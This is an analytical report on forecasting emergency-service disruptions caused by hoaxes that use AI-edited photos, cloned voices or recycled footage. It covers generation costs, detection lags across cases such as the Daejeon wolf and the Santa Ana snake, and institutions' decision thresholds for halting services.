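The older record contains 124 false reports for the 2024–25 school year, but only some future hoaxes will use synthetic media. If that share is 5%, the older record implies 6.2 a year. The share must be estimated from something other than the seven cases, because dividing seven by the older total and then multiplying by that total just gives seven again. With w = 1, the blended rate is (7.5 + 6.2) ÷ 3, or about 4.6 a year, and the AI record gets two-thirds of the weight.

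Changing w makes little difference, since the rate is 3.75 when w is zero and 5.4 when w is four years. The assumed 5% matters more. Mengesha and colleagues express uncertainty about such a figure as a multiplicative factor. A factor of 3 gives a 95% range of 1.7% to 15%, which puts the blended rate between 3.2 and 8.7. Time spent listening to a sample of recorded hoax calls would improve this forecast more than time spent arguing about w.

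Five of the seven AI cases are only suspected. Weighting each of those five at 60% also lowers the blended rate, to 3.9.

The older record is more useful for estimating the forecast's spread than its centre. The Network's four yearly totals have a variance about 140 times their mean, which gives an r of about 1.4. A Poisson forecast with a mean of 4.6 cases has a 90% range of one to eight. A negative binomial forecast with the same mean and the older record's r has a range of zero to 13, and the chance of at least one case in the year falls from 99% to 87%.

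## Does cheaper generation lead to more disruptions?

Forecasts based on past counts of disruptions will be too low if cheaper tools keep adding more. For photos, falling prices probably have little effect now, because an edited photo already costs next to nothing. The skill required has fallen more than the price, so someone with no skill can now add a believable danger to a photo of a real local place. Some of these disruptions would have happened anyway, through an old video or a phone call, and a forecaster should count only the extra ones.

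### The price of a fake in late 2026

On 31 October 2026, a resident of Linhe, in Inner Mongolia, photographed a local hospital from home, used the AI editor in a phone mini-program (a small app that runs inside a larger one) to make the building look as if it were on fire, and posted the picture on a short-video platform. The resident, surnamed Niu, wanted attention and amusement, according to *拍张医院照片用AI修成“火灾现场”，一网民因散布谣言被查* (张, 2026). Police established that there had been no fire and acted against Niu the next day. Nobody reported an evacuation or a fire crew at the hospital, so the case does not count as a disruption.

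An edit like Niu's costs a few cents. Google Cloud charges developers about 3.4 cents for a one-megapixel picture from the image model Nano Banana 2.1, plus less than a fifth of a cent to process the original photo. OpenAI's *Image generation* guide lists a price of 5.3 cents for a square, medium-quality picture from GPT Image 2. Ordinary users can edit photos for free in Google's Gemini app, according to the software company Flowith, though the app adds an invisible watermark to the results.

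Google's fastest image model generates an image in about 4 seconds, and the fuller version takes 20 seconds, according to eesel AI's *Nano Banana 2 Lite pricing* (2026). The person making the image only has to take a photo and type a sentence.

Video costs more. At Google Cloud's rates, ten seconds with sound from its Veo 3.1 models cost between 50 cents and $6, depending on the version and resolution. Google's speech model can copy a voice, and a minute of its output costs about 1.4 cents, a promotional price that doubles in January 2027. ElevenLabs sells instant voice cloning as a ready-made service for $6 a month, according to Dupple's *ElevenLabs pricing in October 2026* (2026).

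| Fake | Price in late 2026 | Time to generate | What the maker has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited photo | Free, or about 3 to 5 cents | Seconds | Take a photo and type a sentence |
| Ten seconds of video with sound | 50 cents to $6 | Usually minutes | Describe the scene |
| One minute of cloned speech | About 1.4 cents, or $6 a month | Seconds | Find a recording of the person and type the words |

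A convincing result may take several tries. Ten tries at a photo cost only about 35 to 55 cents, but ten at the most expensive video cost $60.

### Compared with 2022–23

The price of generating an image has not fallen much since 2023. Google still sells Imagen 1 and 2, its image models from that period, at 2 cents per image generated or edited, less than it charges for its new model. Free tools are not new either. *Communicating the Crisis or Misinforming the Public?* (Elhosary, Issaka et al., 2026) cites an estimate that people generated more than 15 billion images in 2023. The table of documented disruptions has one case from that year, and it involved voices.

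Editing has changed far more than price. Older tools often needed the user to mark the area to change, and they tended to spoil the rest of the picture. Users now type an instruction, and GPT Image 2 automatically preserves the details of the original photo. Google released the first Nano Banana model, which made this kind of editing popular, in August 2025, according to *Google pairs Nano Banana update with video API* (2026). Of the 24 documented disruptions, 22 date from September 2025 or later. The timing suggests that easier editing may have contributed, but the searches for earlier years were limited, rival editing tools were already available, and six of the 22 came from one joke that people copied.

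Video generation prices have fallen sharply. In 2025, Google cut the price of its Veo 3 Fast model from 40 to 15 cents per second of video with sound (The Decoder, *Google Veo 3 adds 1080p 9:16 video and drops prices by half*, 2025). The cheapest version of its successor costs 5 cents a second. In 2022–23, the public tools made short, silent clips that few people would have mistaken for news footage, but synthetic voices were already good enough for hoaxers, as the Torswats calls showed.

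### Is price what limits the number?

Cheaper tools can lead to more attempts, but once an app is free, price no longer deters anyone, so further cuts have no effect. A prankster's other expected costs are also much larger than the price of the edit. For example, a hypothetical one-in-a-thousand chance of a $500 fine has an expected cost of 50 cents, about ten times the price of a 5-cent edit. Many of the known makers were young and probably never weighed that risk, but people who ignore the risk of arrest are unlikely to be deterred by a few cents.

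The Linhe hospital picture cost almost nothing to make. People viewed it and shared it, but no report describes anyone stopping or clearing a service because of it. Making more such pictures would cause more disruptions only if some of them reached someone ready to act on them.

Price could still matter for video. Only two of the 24 documented cases used video, and a teenager who must pay several dollars for a usable clip may well settle for a photo. Google's Gemini Omni Flash model, which launched at 10 cents a second, also edits existing video from typed instructions, according to The Decoder's *Google launches Nano Banana 2 Lite for fast AI images*. If price is holding video hoaxes back, their share of new cases should rise in 2027 as these tools get cheaper, while a flat share would mean price was probably never the obstacle.

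### What an edited photo adds

The best case that AI adds disruptions is that it can show a false event in a place the recipient recognises. A picture of a stranger on the recipient's own sofa seems to prove a break-in in a way that a written message can't. Nobody could find such a picture in an archive, and before these tools a prankster would have needed skill with photo software or a friend willing to pose as the stranger. The picture of Carlisle Bridge had the same advantage, since people in Lancaster could recognise their bridge.

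A doctored photo also spares its maker from lying to a dispatcher. A hoaxer who phones the police has to deceive the dispatcher in real time, and most people would know that this is a crime. Sending the photo to one's mother feels like a joke, but she then makes the emergency call herself and is convincing because she believes it. In nine of the 24 cases, someone who believed the fake alerted the authorities, so the tools may add disruptions mainly by prompting calls from people who sincerely think there is an emergency. That effect depends on how many people have an image editor on their phones and a joke to copy, not on the price per picture.

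### What old footage and plain words can do

A false alarm does not require AI. In September 2025, an old video from somewhere else circulated in the southern Indian district of Jayashankar Bhupalpally with the claim that the embankment of the Ghanpur reservoir had burst and that water was about to engulf nearby villages. According to Deccan Chronicle's *Fake Flood Video Leads to Panic in Bhupalpally District* (2025), relatives phoned villagers near two reservoirs, and many of them began packing to leave. District officials alerted their staff and ordered an urgent inspection, and engineers found the embankments intact.

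The Ghanpur case closely resembles the one at Lancaster, apart from the origin of the material. In both, an alarming image worried the public, and engineers were sent to inspect a structure that was sound. Because the Ghanpur clip was recycled footage, a forecaster who counts only AI cases would miss it, although the operators had much the same problem.

Recycled footage was also more common than AI footage after the flood that struck Nepal on 26 August 2026 and killed at least 616 people. Climate Fact Checks' *How To Tell If A Disaster Video Is AI-Generated Or Fake* (2026) sorts false flood videos from that season in South Asia into five kinds and calls real footage from the wrong place or year "the largest category by a distance". One clip, supposedly of the first moments in Nepal, combined footage of a 2024 dam failure at a mine in Myanmar with footage of a house falling into a river in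 Montana in 2022. The guide gives no totals, but of the 14 examples it describes, 11 are misplaced real footage, one is AI-generated, one is a staged video, and one is a scene from an Indonesian television series. These examples were chosen to teach readers, so the ratio is only a rough indication.

AI clips also get reused. In *FAKE Video Does NOT Show F-16 Causing Nepal Floods*, Thompson (2026) traced a video of a jet bombing a dam to a clip that had been online with an AI watermark since at least May. Someone cropped the clip, joined it to genuine security-camera footage of the flood and presented the result as evidence of sabotage. They did not have to pay to generate it, so even a sharp rise in the price of AI video would not have stopped them.

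Hoaxers who threaten airlines by email or social media don't need footage, and their messages were free to send long before image generators existed. In a review of 2025 summarised by Resilient Media for Democracy Observatory (2025), experienced fact-checkers at the German broadcaster DW judged simple edits of real footage to be just as effective at misleading people as complex AI, though they did not measure this.

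Recycled footage is a good substitute for generated footage when a hoax is about a flood, a wildfire or a landslide. One bursting embankment looks much like another, so a clip from elsewhere could pass for Ghanpur. Recycled footage works poorly when the hoax depends on a place the viewer knows, as in Lancaster, where no old clip would have shown a hole in that particular viaduct.

### AI's share of false images

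Nobody seems to have measured what share of false pictures and videos in 2025–26 came from AI. The nearest regular figure comes from the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), a fact-checking network. Its coordinator, Tommaso Canetta, told EESC, an EU advisory body, that the network's figures come from a monthly questionnaire to its members. According to EDMO's *FIFA World Cup 2026* (2026), AI content was the subject of 210 of the 1,361 fact-checks (15%) that members in the EU and Norway published in June 2026.

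The share has fluctuated rather than risen steadily. EDMO's *AI-generated disinformation hits a new record in October as information integrity crumbles* (2025) reported a high in autumn 2025. The share was about 20% in January 2026, 17% in February (EDMO, 2026) and about 11% in May, then partly recovered in June. EDMO attributes the recovery mainly to a craze for AI videos of World Cup fans, which is unrelated to emergencies.

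These percentages understate AI's share of false images, because the totals include written claims such as invented quotations. If half of June's fact-checks had been about pictures or videos, including all the AI items, AI's share of that half would have been about 31%. The figures also depend on what fact-checkers choose to check.

Academic work does not fill the gap. Elhosary and colleagues studied 83 AI visuals that circulated on X during the January 2025 California wildfires. They selected only posts that fact-checkers had already flagged as AI-generated, so their sample cannot show how common such visuals were. They repeat the concern that AI images hampered the emergency response, but describe the news stories behind such concerns as anecdotal.

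Even with a precise share, a forecaster would not know how many disruptions to attribute to AI. Most false images never reach a controller or dispatcher, and the AI share among those that do may be very different.

### Counting only the extra disruptions

Some AI-based disruptions replace ones that would have happened by other means. The increase that AI causes is therefore:

extra disruptions = AI-based disruptions − disruptions that would have happened with other material

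Suppose hoaxes caused 100 disruptions a year in some country before AI tools arrived. In a later year, 20 disruptions involve AI, of which ten are threats against schools and ten are pranks with edited photos. Suppose also that without AI, 80% of the threats would still have come by phone or in a note, and 20% of the pranks would have happened with some other trick. Then eight threats and two pranks would have occurred anyway, so AI added ten disruptions. The annual total rises to 110, while disruptions without AI fall to 90 because AI replaced other methods in ten cases.

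A forecaster who adds all 20 AI cases to the old count of 100 gets 120 and counts ten disruptions twice. Adding them to the later count of 90 gives the correct total, 110. The estimate of about 4.6 AI cases a year at American schools needs the same correction. If 80% of those would have happened without AI, AI would add only about one disruption a year to the total.

The number of extra disruptions can even be negative. If a student who would have closed the school by phoning in a bomb threat instead sends an AI picture that the principal recognises as fake, AI has prevented a disruption. The second term in the formula must therefore include hoaxes that failed because their makers chose AI.

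The 24 documented cases can be roughly sorted by whether words alone could have replaced the synthetic media. Seven would have been hard to cause without an edited photo: the six rows of "homeless man" pranks and the leopard on the student's balcony in Lucknow. Another 11 could easily have started with words alone: the eight school cases, the Torswats calls, the hostage call in Kansas and the burning truck in Manila. The remaining six, including Carlisle Bridge, could go either way. If every case that words could have caused would have happened without AI, then AI added between seven and 13 of the 24, depending on how the unclear six are counted.

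Seven is a cautious minimum, because some hoaxes that were possible without AI might still not have happened without it. A student who edits a gun into a photo as a joke might never phone in a threat. Police could ask the people they catch whether they would have made a threat without AI, but suspects have good reason to say they were joking. Annual totals cannot yet show whether AI has led to more disruptions, at least in American schools, because they vary too much. The Educator's School Safety Network's count fell by 34 between its two latest school years, nearly five times the seven AI cases on record.

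## How long does a fake go undetected?

A fake that disrupts a railway for 90 minutes and one that misleads a city for days each add one disruption to the annual total. How long the disruption lasts depends largely on how quickly someone finds out that the picture is false. In the cases with usable times, that took from under 90 minutes to about a week. Usually, someone went to look or the person who made the fake revealed it. No known case ended because software identified the fake.

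### Four parts of the delay

The time between a fake's appearance and the return to normal has four parts:

1. from posting to arrival at an organisation that can act on it
2. from arrival to action
3. from action to the finding that the material is fake, which is the detection lag
4. from that finding to the resumption of service or a public correction

At Lancaster, the first part took at most 67 minutes, which was the time between the earthquake and Network Rail's response. The second part took almost no time, and the third and fourth together took about 90 minutes.

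Only the last two parts add to the length of a disruption. The first two affect whether one happens, because a fake causes no disruption if someone exposes it before an organisation acts. A social media company that removes false pictures can help only during the first part, which is often very short and does not occur when a hoaxer phones the police.

An organisation can also end its response without learning how the picture was made. Network Rail, for example, reopened the line once it knew the bridge was sound. The lag therefore ends when the organisation concludes that the pictured scene is false.

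### Daejeon, April 2026

On 8 April 2026, a two-year-old wolf called Neukgu dug under a fence at O-World, a zoo in the South Korean city of Daejeon. PetaPixel's *Man Arrested Over AI Image of Wolf That Escaped From Korean Zoo* (2026) reports that within hours a 40-year-old man posted a picture of the wolf trotting down a street. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1484*, police allege he used ChatGPT to add the wolf to a photo of a Daejeon street and posted the result in a company group chat.

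Someone reported the picture to the search authorities. The city then sent residents an emergency text saying that the wolf had gone towards the O-World intersection, and officials used the picture in their briefings. Search teams moved from the hills near the zoo to the neighbourhood of Sajung-dong (The Asia Business Daily's *"I Did It for Fun"... Man in His 40s Arrested*). The city also posted the picture on X, and the news agency AFP distributed it abroad before withdrawing it.

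The best evidence of when the city learned the photo was fake is *One AI-Generated Wolf Photo Threw South Korea Into Chaos* (2026), a blog post that relays AFP's reporting. It says that city, fire and police officials confirmed to AFP between 13 and 15 April that the photo was almost certainly AI-generated. If the text went out on the day of the escape, the detection lag was at most five to seven days. It could have been shorter, because officials may have reached that conclusion before confirming it to AFP.

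Police traced the man by comparing the picture with CCTV footage from around the zoo, then checking his use of AI programs. If the same cameras covered the intersection on 8 April, someone could have checked that day whether a wolf had walked through it. A city spokesperson cited urgency, which is a fair explanation for the first few hours but a weaker one for the following days.

### Did the picture delay the capture by nine days?

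The Star's *South Korea arrests man for spreading AI-generated image of escaped wolf* reports that police told AFP after the arrest that the image had "delayed the capture of the wolf by as many as nine days". The wolf escaped on 8 April and searchers caught him on 17 April, so nine days is the entire time he was free. A delay that long is possible only if they would otherwise have caught him almost at once.

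The fake picture alone is unlikely to explain why the wolf stayed free for nine days. He kept evading searchers despite several genuine sightings, and the authorities had already deployed drones, thermal cameras and hundreds of firefighters, police officers and troops. RTÉ's *Wolf recaptured nine days after escape from South Korean zoo* reports that earlier capture attempts had failed. He also stayed free for at least two days after officials confirmed that the picture was fake.

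The picture may still have seriously hindered the search early on, when the wolf was probably close to the zoo and the search teams were looking elsewhere. A delay of hours, or perhaps a day or two, fits the evidence better than nine days, though nobody has published a search log that would settle it. The police also had a reason to prefer a high figure, since they had arrested the man for obstructing official duties. The OECD's software-written summary nevertheless states as fact that the picture delayed the capture.

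An estimate of the disruption caused by the fake picture should include only the misleading alert and the move to Sajung-dong. A nearby primary school closed because a real wolf was loose, and the search would have gone ahead without the picture.

### Santa Ana, September 2026

On Monday 28 September 2026, a resident of Santa Ana, California, told police he had seen a Gaboon viper, a highly venomous African snake, in a tree in his neighbourhood, and gave them a photo. Police warned the public on social media and brought in reptile experts to help search. Virata (2026), *Gaboon Viper Sighting In Orange County CA Deemed False*, dates the report to 29 September, but that must be a day late, because a copy of the news story Ferrara (2026), *Extremely venomous African viper loose in [Santa Ana] Southern California neighborhood* appeared on a web forum at 7:08 p.m. on the 28th.

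People online doubted the photo from the start. Gaboon vipers are heavy snakes that live on the ground and climb badly, so a tree was an odd place to find one. On the Monday, the man told CBS News that the image was not AI-generated, according to *Investigation Launches into Phony Report of Venomous Snake in Santa Ana* (2026). When detectives spoke to him again on the Tuesday, he admitted that the image was AI-generated and that his report was false.

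His admission was public by 4:42 p.m., when *Report of Venomous Snake on the Loose in Santa Ana was Bogus* (2026) appeared. Twelve minutes later, The Korea Daily's *Gaboon viper* (2026) reported the police warning as current, though it added that officials were looking into whether the images were AI-generated. A correction does not reach everyone who saw the warning, so the fourth part of the delay can last longer for the public than for the police.

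The fake could have gone undetected for between about 5 and 41 hours, depending on when on Monday the police first acted and when on Tuesday the man confessed. The natural estimate is about a day.

### Lags in the other cases

The table of 24 documented cases omits Santa Ana, which passes all three tests for a disruption. It also omits a hoax in Vietnam, where a woman believed an AI picture of a crocodile that her daughter had made as a joke. She reported it, and the authorities warned residents and searched until the daughter confessed (Seoul Shinmun's *딸 보낸 ‘80㎏ 악어 사진’에 화들짝…신고한 엄마에 44만원 ‘벌금’, 왜* (2026)). Adding both would raise the 2026 count from 10 to 12. With the undated tiger hoax in Odisha, the total is at least 27.

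Few of these cases have reported detection times. For three of the six below, the only indication is how long people spent searching, which may differ from how long they took to conclude that the material was fake.

| Case | What the organisation did | How the doubt ended | Approximate detection lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lancaster, December 2025 | Stopped trains | Engineers inspected the bridge | Under 90 minutes |
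| Newark, October 2025 | Searched for monkeys | Officials judged the photo likely to be AI-generated | A few hours |
| Lucknow, September 2025 | Sent nine teams after a leopard | Authorities checked CCTV and traced the picture | Hours |
| Jabalpur, by March 2026 | Searched for a crashed plane | Search found nothing, and police identified the maker | A night |
| Santa Ana, September 2026 | Warned the public and searched | The man who reported the snake confessed | About a day |
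| Daejeon, April 2026 | Sent an alert and moved a search | Officials concluded that AI had made the picture | Up to five to seven days |

The median time to detection falls between the Lucknow and Jabalpur cases, somewhere between several hours and a night. Times range from under 90 minutes to as much as a week.

The true median for all disruptions is probably much lower, because the press tends to miss short ones. Suppose that 90 fakes are exposed after half an hour and ten after ten hours, and that the chance of press coverage is proportional to the time to exposure. The short cases then have a total weight of 45 and the long ones 100, so about 69% of the reported cases would be long. The median in the press would be ten hours, while the true median would be 30 minutes.

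### Going to look

Physical inspection is the most reliable check when the supposed danger cannot move or hide. On 24 March 2026, a man in Lake Mary, Florida, showed a sheriff's deputy a video of people getting into the deputy's patrol car, which was parked outside. The deputy walked out and found the car undisturbed, according to True Crime News' *Man arrested for creating deepfake video to prank cop* (2026). This check did not require the deputy to know that the video was AI-generated.

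Animals are much harder to rule out, and four of the six cases in the table involve them. Suppose police think a report of a snake is as likely to be true as false, and a search would find a real snake half the time. After one fruitless search, the chance that a snake is there is

(0.5 × 0.5) ÷ (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5) = 1/3

A second, independent search that finds nothing lowers the probability that the hazard is real to one in five. Engineers inspecting a bridge would find a large hole perhaps 99% of the time, so a single visit that finds nothing lowers the same starting probability to about 1%. Network Rail could therefore finish in 90 minutes, while the search in Santa Ana could not rule out a deadly snake under someone's porch.

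Tracing the picture to its source ended the search in Santa Ana, and a confession also exposed the Vietnamese crocodile. It helps to ask whether the person who supplied a picture can show the original file. In the false report in St Petersburg, Florida, the picture was days older than the alleged attack, according to The Independent. This check takes minutes if the person cooperates, but it doesn't work when the picture has passed through several hands and nobody knows who took it.

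Experts on a picture's subject can also raise doubts quickly. Wildlife specialists in Sacramento County, California, judged images of a mountain lion false from the animal's body, size and movement (Abridged's *‘It’s fake.’ AI-edited images cause real concern over mountain lion*). But the case still took up wildlife officers' time, and an expert's doubt can be hard to act on. For example, an expert may doubt a picture of a snake because the species doesn't live in the area, but the snake could be an escaped pet.

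A danger can be real even when the picture of it is proven to be AI-generated. The Friends of Snakes Society, an Indian snake-rescue group, screens the photos people send to its helpline. Many callers who sent AI-generated photos did have a real snake, and had generated the picture because they feared they would not be believed. The group therefore sends a team whenever it has any doubt. An organisation that stood down each time it spotted an AI picture would shorten its average detection lag, but would sometimes fail to help people in real danger.

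### Software, watermarks and crowds

Reverse image search looks for earlier copies of a picture online. It works well on recycled footage, such as the old video that alarmed villagers near the Ghanpur reservoir, because an earlier copy with a different date or place exposes the false claim. A new AI picture has no earlier copy. If someone made it by editing a genuine photo, the search might find that photo, but not if the maker took it privately, as the student in Lucknow did with his balcony selfie.

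Automated detectors estimate from patterns in a file whether AI made it. Santa Ana police ran the snake photo through AI tools and could not determine its origin, according to KFI AM 640's *Fake Snake* (2026). One inconclusive result from a brief radio-station item is weak evidence of how accurate detectors are. Detectors tend to do worse on images from generators newer than those they were trained on, and on copies that messaging apps have compressed. Laboratory tests therefore likely overstate their accuracy on a photo that reaches a control room by phone.

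Even a fairly good detector would not settle many cases. Suppose the public sends a police force 1,000 pictures of apparent emergencies, of which 100 are fake. A detector that catches 80% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of genuine pictures would flag 80 fakes and 45 genuine pictures, so 36% of the flagged pictures would show real emergencies. If only ten were fake, it would flag eight fakes and about 50 genuine pictures. A dispatcher could ask more questions about a flagged picture, but the flag would not justify sending nobody.

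Watermarks are more conclusive when they are present. Police in Cicero, New York, received a photo of damage to a man's car, which he blamed on ice falling from a police vehicle. The photo had a Meta AI watermark, according to *Man Accused of Using AI to Try to Scam N.Y. Police Department*. Officers also found the car undamaged at his home, and police footage showed no build-up of ice on their vehicle. This was an attempt to obtain money, not a disruption, but the watermark would have been just as telling in a photo of a collapsed bridge.

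A missing watermark is much weaker evidence. Some generators add none, and a hoaxer can crop out a visible one, as someone did with the AI clip of a jet bombing a dam in Nepal. A screenshot also lacks the original file's content credentials, which are signed records of its origin and edits. Suppose 30 of the 100 fakes in the example still had a readable mark when they reached the police. Removing those would leave 70 fakes among 970 pictures, so the share of fakes would fall only from 10% to about 7%.

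X's Community Notes, which let users add context to a post, are poorly suited to emergencies. A note becomes visible only after enough contributors who usually disagree with one another have rated it helpful. That often takes hours or longer, while the trains at Lancaster were running again after 90 minutes. Notes also cannot appear on a photo that someone sends to a parent or a 911 dispatcher, and the Daejeon picture began in a private group chat. A note could have helped only after the city posted the picture on X, and by then the city had already accepted it as real.

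| Check | When it works well | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | The danger is fixed and visible | Animals and people can move or hide |
| Asking for the original file | The sender took or made the picture | The sender may lie or be unknown |
| Reverse image search | Recycled footage | A newly made picture has no earlier copy |
| Automated detector | As a prompt for more questions | Flags some real emergencies |
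| Watermark or content credentials | The mark is still there | Its absence proves little |
| Community Notes | Posts that circulate publicly for days | Too slow, and absent from private messages |

The fourth part of the delay, sending the correction, should be the easiest to shorten. During a drill, Dong-gu, a district of the South Korean city of Daegu, sent residents a false emergency text about a fire at a large outlet. It sent a correction eight minutes later, according to The Asia Business Daily's *'Large Outlet Fire Incident' Disaster Alert*. The district knew at once what had gone wrong, whereas Daejeon had to work out that its evidence was false. South Korean local governments can evidently correct a text within minutes, so most of Daejeon's delay must have come before officials knew their text was wrong.

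### Why forecasters should track the lag

A count of disruptions leaves out how long they last. The total time lost is

disruption hours = number of disruptions × average duration

If ten disruptions in one year average six hours each, they last 60 hours in total. If the following year has 20 that average two hours, the count has doubled but the total has fallen to 40 hours. A forecaster who tracked only the count would report that the problem had become twice as bad. Total hours can also rise while the count falls, if fakes become rarer but harder to disprove.

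The formula uses the mean duration, and the median can be a poor substitute for it. If the six cases in the table are given rough values of 1.5, 3, 5, 10, 24 and 144 hours, the median is 7.5 hours and the mean is about 31. Daejeon accounts for 77% of the total, and without it the mean is under nine hours. Counting all 144 hours as disruption would be wrong, because the real search for the wolf would have continued anyway. How a forecaster treats this case affects the mean more than any plausible error in the other five.

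Better checking can make the average lag look worse. Suppose a railway has ten halts in a year, eight lasting an hour and two lasting 20 hours, for an average of 4.8 hours. If it then installs cameras that let staff dismiss six of the fakes behind the one-hour halts without stopping any trains, the four remaining halts average 10.5 hours. The average lag is therefore informative only alongside the number of disruptions and, ideally, the number of fakes that staff dismissed before acting.

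Collecting this information would take little effort, because control rooms and dispatchers already record when a report arrives, when staff act and when they stand down. If only some of these times are known for a case, a forecaster can record the shortest and longest possible lag, such as 5 to 41 hours for Santa Ana. Statistical methods for interval-censored data, in which each value is known only to lie within a range, can then estimate the median lag without guessing exact times.

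## Why do institutions act on a picture, and what could change that?

When a picture of a broken bridge arrives, the operator has to decide whether to stop trains before anyone can finish checking. Ignoring real damage could kill passengers, which is far worse than delaying them needlessly. Network Rail could therefore reasonably stop the trains at Lancaster because of a picture that its staff had no particular reason to believe.

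### The halt threshold

Call p the chance that the danger is real, L the loss if it is real and the operator ignores it, and c the cost of stopping. Carrying on has an expected cost of p × L, so stopping is the cheaper choice when

p × L > c, or equivalently p > c ÷ L

The halt threshold is the ratio c ÷ L. Suppose, with invented figures, that stopping a line costs £20,000 (c) and that a train running onto a collapsed bridge would cost £50 million (L) in deaths, injuries and damage. The threshold is then 0.04%, or one in 2,500. If 999 of every 1,000 pictures of a collapsed bridge are fake, the probability p that a picture is real is 0.1%, and carrying on has an expected cost of £50,000. That is two and a half times the cost of stopping, so a controller who is 99.9% sure that the picture is fake should still stop the trains.

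The answer depends heavily on L, which should include only the loss that stopping would prevent. If drivers would see the damage and brake in time four times out of five, L falls to £10 million and the threshold rises to 0.2%, so the same picture would no longer justify a halt.

Institutions also have to weigh the harm that their response could do. Stopping a train is fairly safe, but armed police who respond to a swatting call may hurt someone in the house. Police therefore have more reason than a railway to look for confirmation first, even though ignoring a real emergency could be just as terrible.

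### More fakes, more halts

Suppose that each year the railway receives one genuine picture of a dangerous bridge and some number of fakes that staff cannot tell apart from it. With nine fakes, the probability p that a given picture is genuine is 10%, and with 99 it is 1%. At the illustrative threshold of one in 2,500, stopping trains remains the right choice up to about 2,500 fakes a year, so each extra fake until then causes an extra halt.

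The cost of those halts rises in proportion to the number of fakes. A hundred fakes a year would cost the railway £2 million, and 2,500 would cost £50 million, as much as the accident that the halts prevent. Long before that point, the railway would save money by paying for a faster way to check.

An organisation with few staff reaches its limit sooner, because each false alarm takes a team away from a genuine call. The forest department in Pune, India, receives around 25 calls about leopards a day, many of them based on manipulated or misleading visuals, according to The Free Press Journal's *Pune Forest Dept Struggles With Fake Leopard Photos & Videos*. The head of a local rescue charity told the newspaper that the fakes were delaying the response to genuine cases. The same search therefore disrupts other work more on a busy day than on a quiet one.

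### Slowing down and looking first

Operators can also do something between stopping and carrying on, such as telling drivers to go slowly and watch the track. Suppose this costs £2,000 and prevents 90% of the loss. The table compares the expected costs, again with invented figures.

| Chance that the danger is real | Carry on | Slow the trains | Stop the trains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | £500 | £2,050 | £20,000 |
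| 1 in 1,000 | £50,000 | £7,000 | £20,000 |
| 1 in 100 | £500,000 | £52,000 | £20,000 |

With these figures, slowing the trains is the cheapest response to the picture if it has a 0.1% chance of being true, and stopping them becomes cheaper only above 0.36%. A railway with a reliable middle option, such as slowing trains, can therefore respond to many more fakes before they become expensive.

A camera or sensor helps by changing p, the estimated chance of danger, within minutes. If a camera pointed at the bridge would miss one danger in ten, footage showing no danger lowers that chance from one in 1,000 to about one in 10,000. That is below the halt threshold, so trains can keep running and nobody has to visit the site.

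The same camera is not enough after an earthquake. If p starts at 10%, a clear view lowers it only to about 1.1%, far above the threshold. Getting p down to about 0.01% would take three independent checks of that quality, such as a camera, a movement sensor on the structure and a report from a driver who had just crossed. Checks that share a weakness, such as two cameras in the dark, would lower p much less. The flood camera near Maryborough in Queensland was useful partly because the supposed damage was so large that any view of the bridge would have disproved it.

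Sometimes the quickest way to check a picture is to find the place it shows. BOOM's *A Student's ChatGPT Prank Sent An Entire City Hunting For Phantom Leopards* reports that police and forest staff in Lucknow had to look for paw prints, question residents and watch CCTV footage because of six or seven viral leopard images, all hoaxes. When officers reached the house in one photo, the student was standing on the balcony, and he admitted he had used an AI app.

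### India's threat-assessment committees

In October 2024, during a wave of hoaxes, India changed how it judges bomb threats. A committee of security, police, airport and airline officials at each airport classes a threat as specific or non-specific. Until that month, a message that gave a flight number counted as specific, according to Rediff's *Protocol tweaked amid spate of bomb threats to flights* (2024). The plane then had to divert or make an emergency landing, and staff held the passengers in the terminal until they had searched the bags and the aircraft.

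Anyone with a flight schedule could disrupt a flight with a hoax bomb threat. On 15 October 2024, an Air India flight from Delhi to Chicago diverted to Iqaluit, in the Canadian Arctic, after one such threat, according to Flightradar24's *Indian airlines face multiple hoax bomb threats in October 2024*. By 17 October, hoaxes had disrupted at least 20 flights, according to Crisis24's *India* (2024).

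Under new guidelines from 19 October, the committees must judge the sender as well as the message. According to Rediff's *New rules* (2024), they consider whether the sender is identifiable, belongs to a terrorist group or has a plausible motive, and whether the account is anonymous or has threatened other flights. They also consider whether a VIP is on board, which could make an attack more likely and more damaging.

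Two nights after the guidelines came out, one account on X threatened 30 flights in under an hour, ten from each of three airlines. Committees at seven airports dismissed all 30 threats. A sender who claims to have put bombs on 30 planes is much less believable than one who names a single plane, but the old rule would have treated each message as specific.

The change very probably reduced the disruption from each threat. A security officer told the news agency PTI that by 30 October the committees had dismissed threats to more than 400 flights in a few days, and that most of those threats would previously have counted as specific. Staff still carried out limited checks, much like the railway that slows its trains. Nobody seems to have published a monthly count of diverted flights, which would show how much disruption the guidelines prevented.

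The guidelines are a weaker explanation for the sharp fall in threats after October. Threats that a committee dismisses are still counted, so sorting cannot lower the total directly. Sorting could lower it indirectly if hoaxers lost interest once planes stopped diverting, but that did not happen at once. The wave had affected about 140 flights by 22 October and more than 510 by 30 October, so hundreds of the threats came after the new guidelines. Suspensions and restrictions on 20 to 25 accounts may have contributed to the fall, and waves of copying often end on their own.

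This kind of sorting works only while hoaxes look different from real threats. A hoaxer who knows the questions could use an old account and threaten one flight, and a real attacker could use a new account. Staff can ask similar questions about a picture: who took it, when, whether anyone else has reported the same thing, and whether the sender has been to the place it shows. Hoaxers will probably learn those questions too.

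### A snake-rescue helpline in Telangana

The Friends of Snakes Society runs a 24-hour helpline in the southern Indian state of Telangana and asks callers for photos. It began receiving AI-generated ones in January 2026. It received five to ten a month through June and has received several a day since the start of July. The society attributes the increase to easier access to image generators.

Experienced volunteers look at each suspicious photo first. Image generators often produce rattlesnakes, boas or African vipers instead of Indian species, or draw snakes that have impossible scales and seem to float above the floor. If the volunteers cannot decide, they use detection software. Some senders photograph a screen displaying the image, and the resulting grain hides the traces that would show it was generated.

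The society has identified three main reasons people send fakes, based on well over a hundred such reports. The most common is that the caller saw a real snake but could not photograph it before it disappeared. Factory staff sometimes send AI images to their managers to get work stopped for the day or to get leave, and the society writes that an image is now enough to stop a shift. Pranks are the least common reason but waste the most effort, because the team arrives and nobody answers the phone.

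The p in the formula is the chance that the danger is real, which is easy to confuse with the chance that the picture is real. The second can be much lower, as the helpline's experience shows. Even when a caller's photo is certainly AI-generated, there may be a better-than-even chance of a snake behind the cupboard. Because the society sends a team whenever it has any doubt, screening can give the team better information before it leaves but can prevent only some of the wasted trips.

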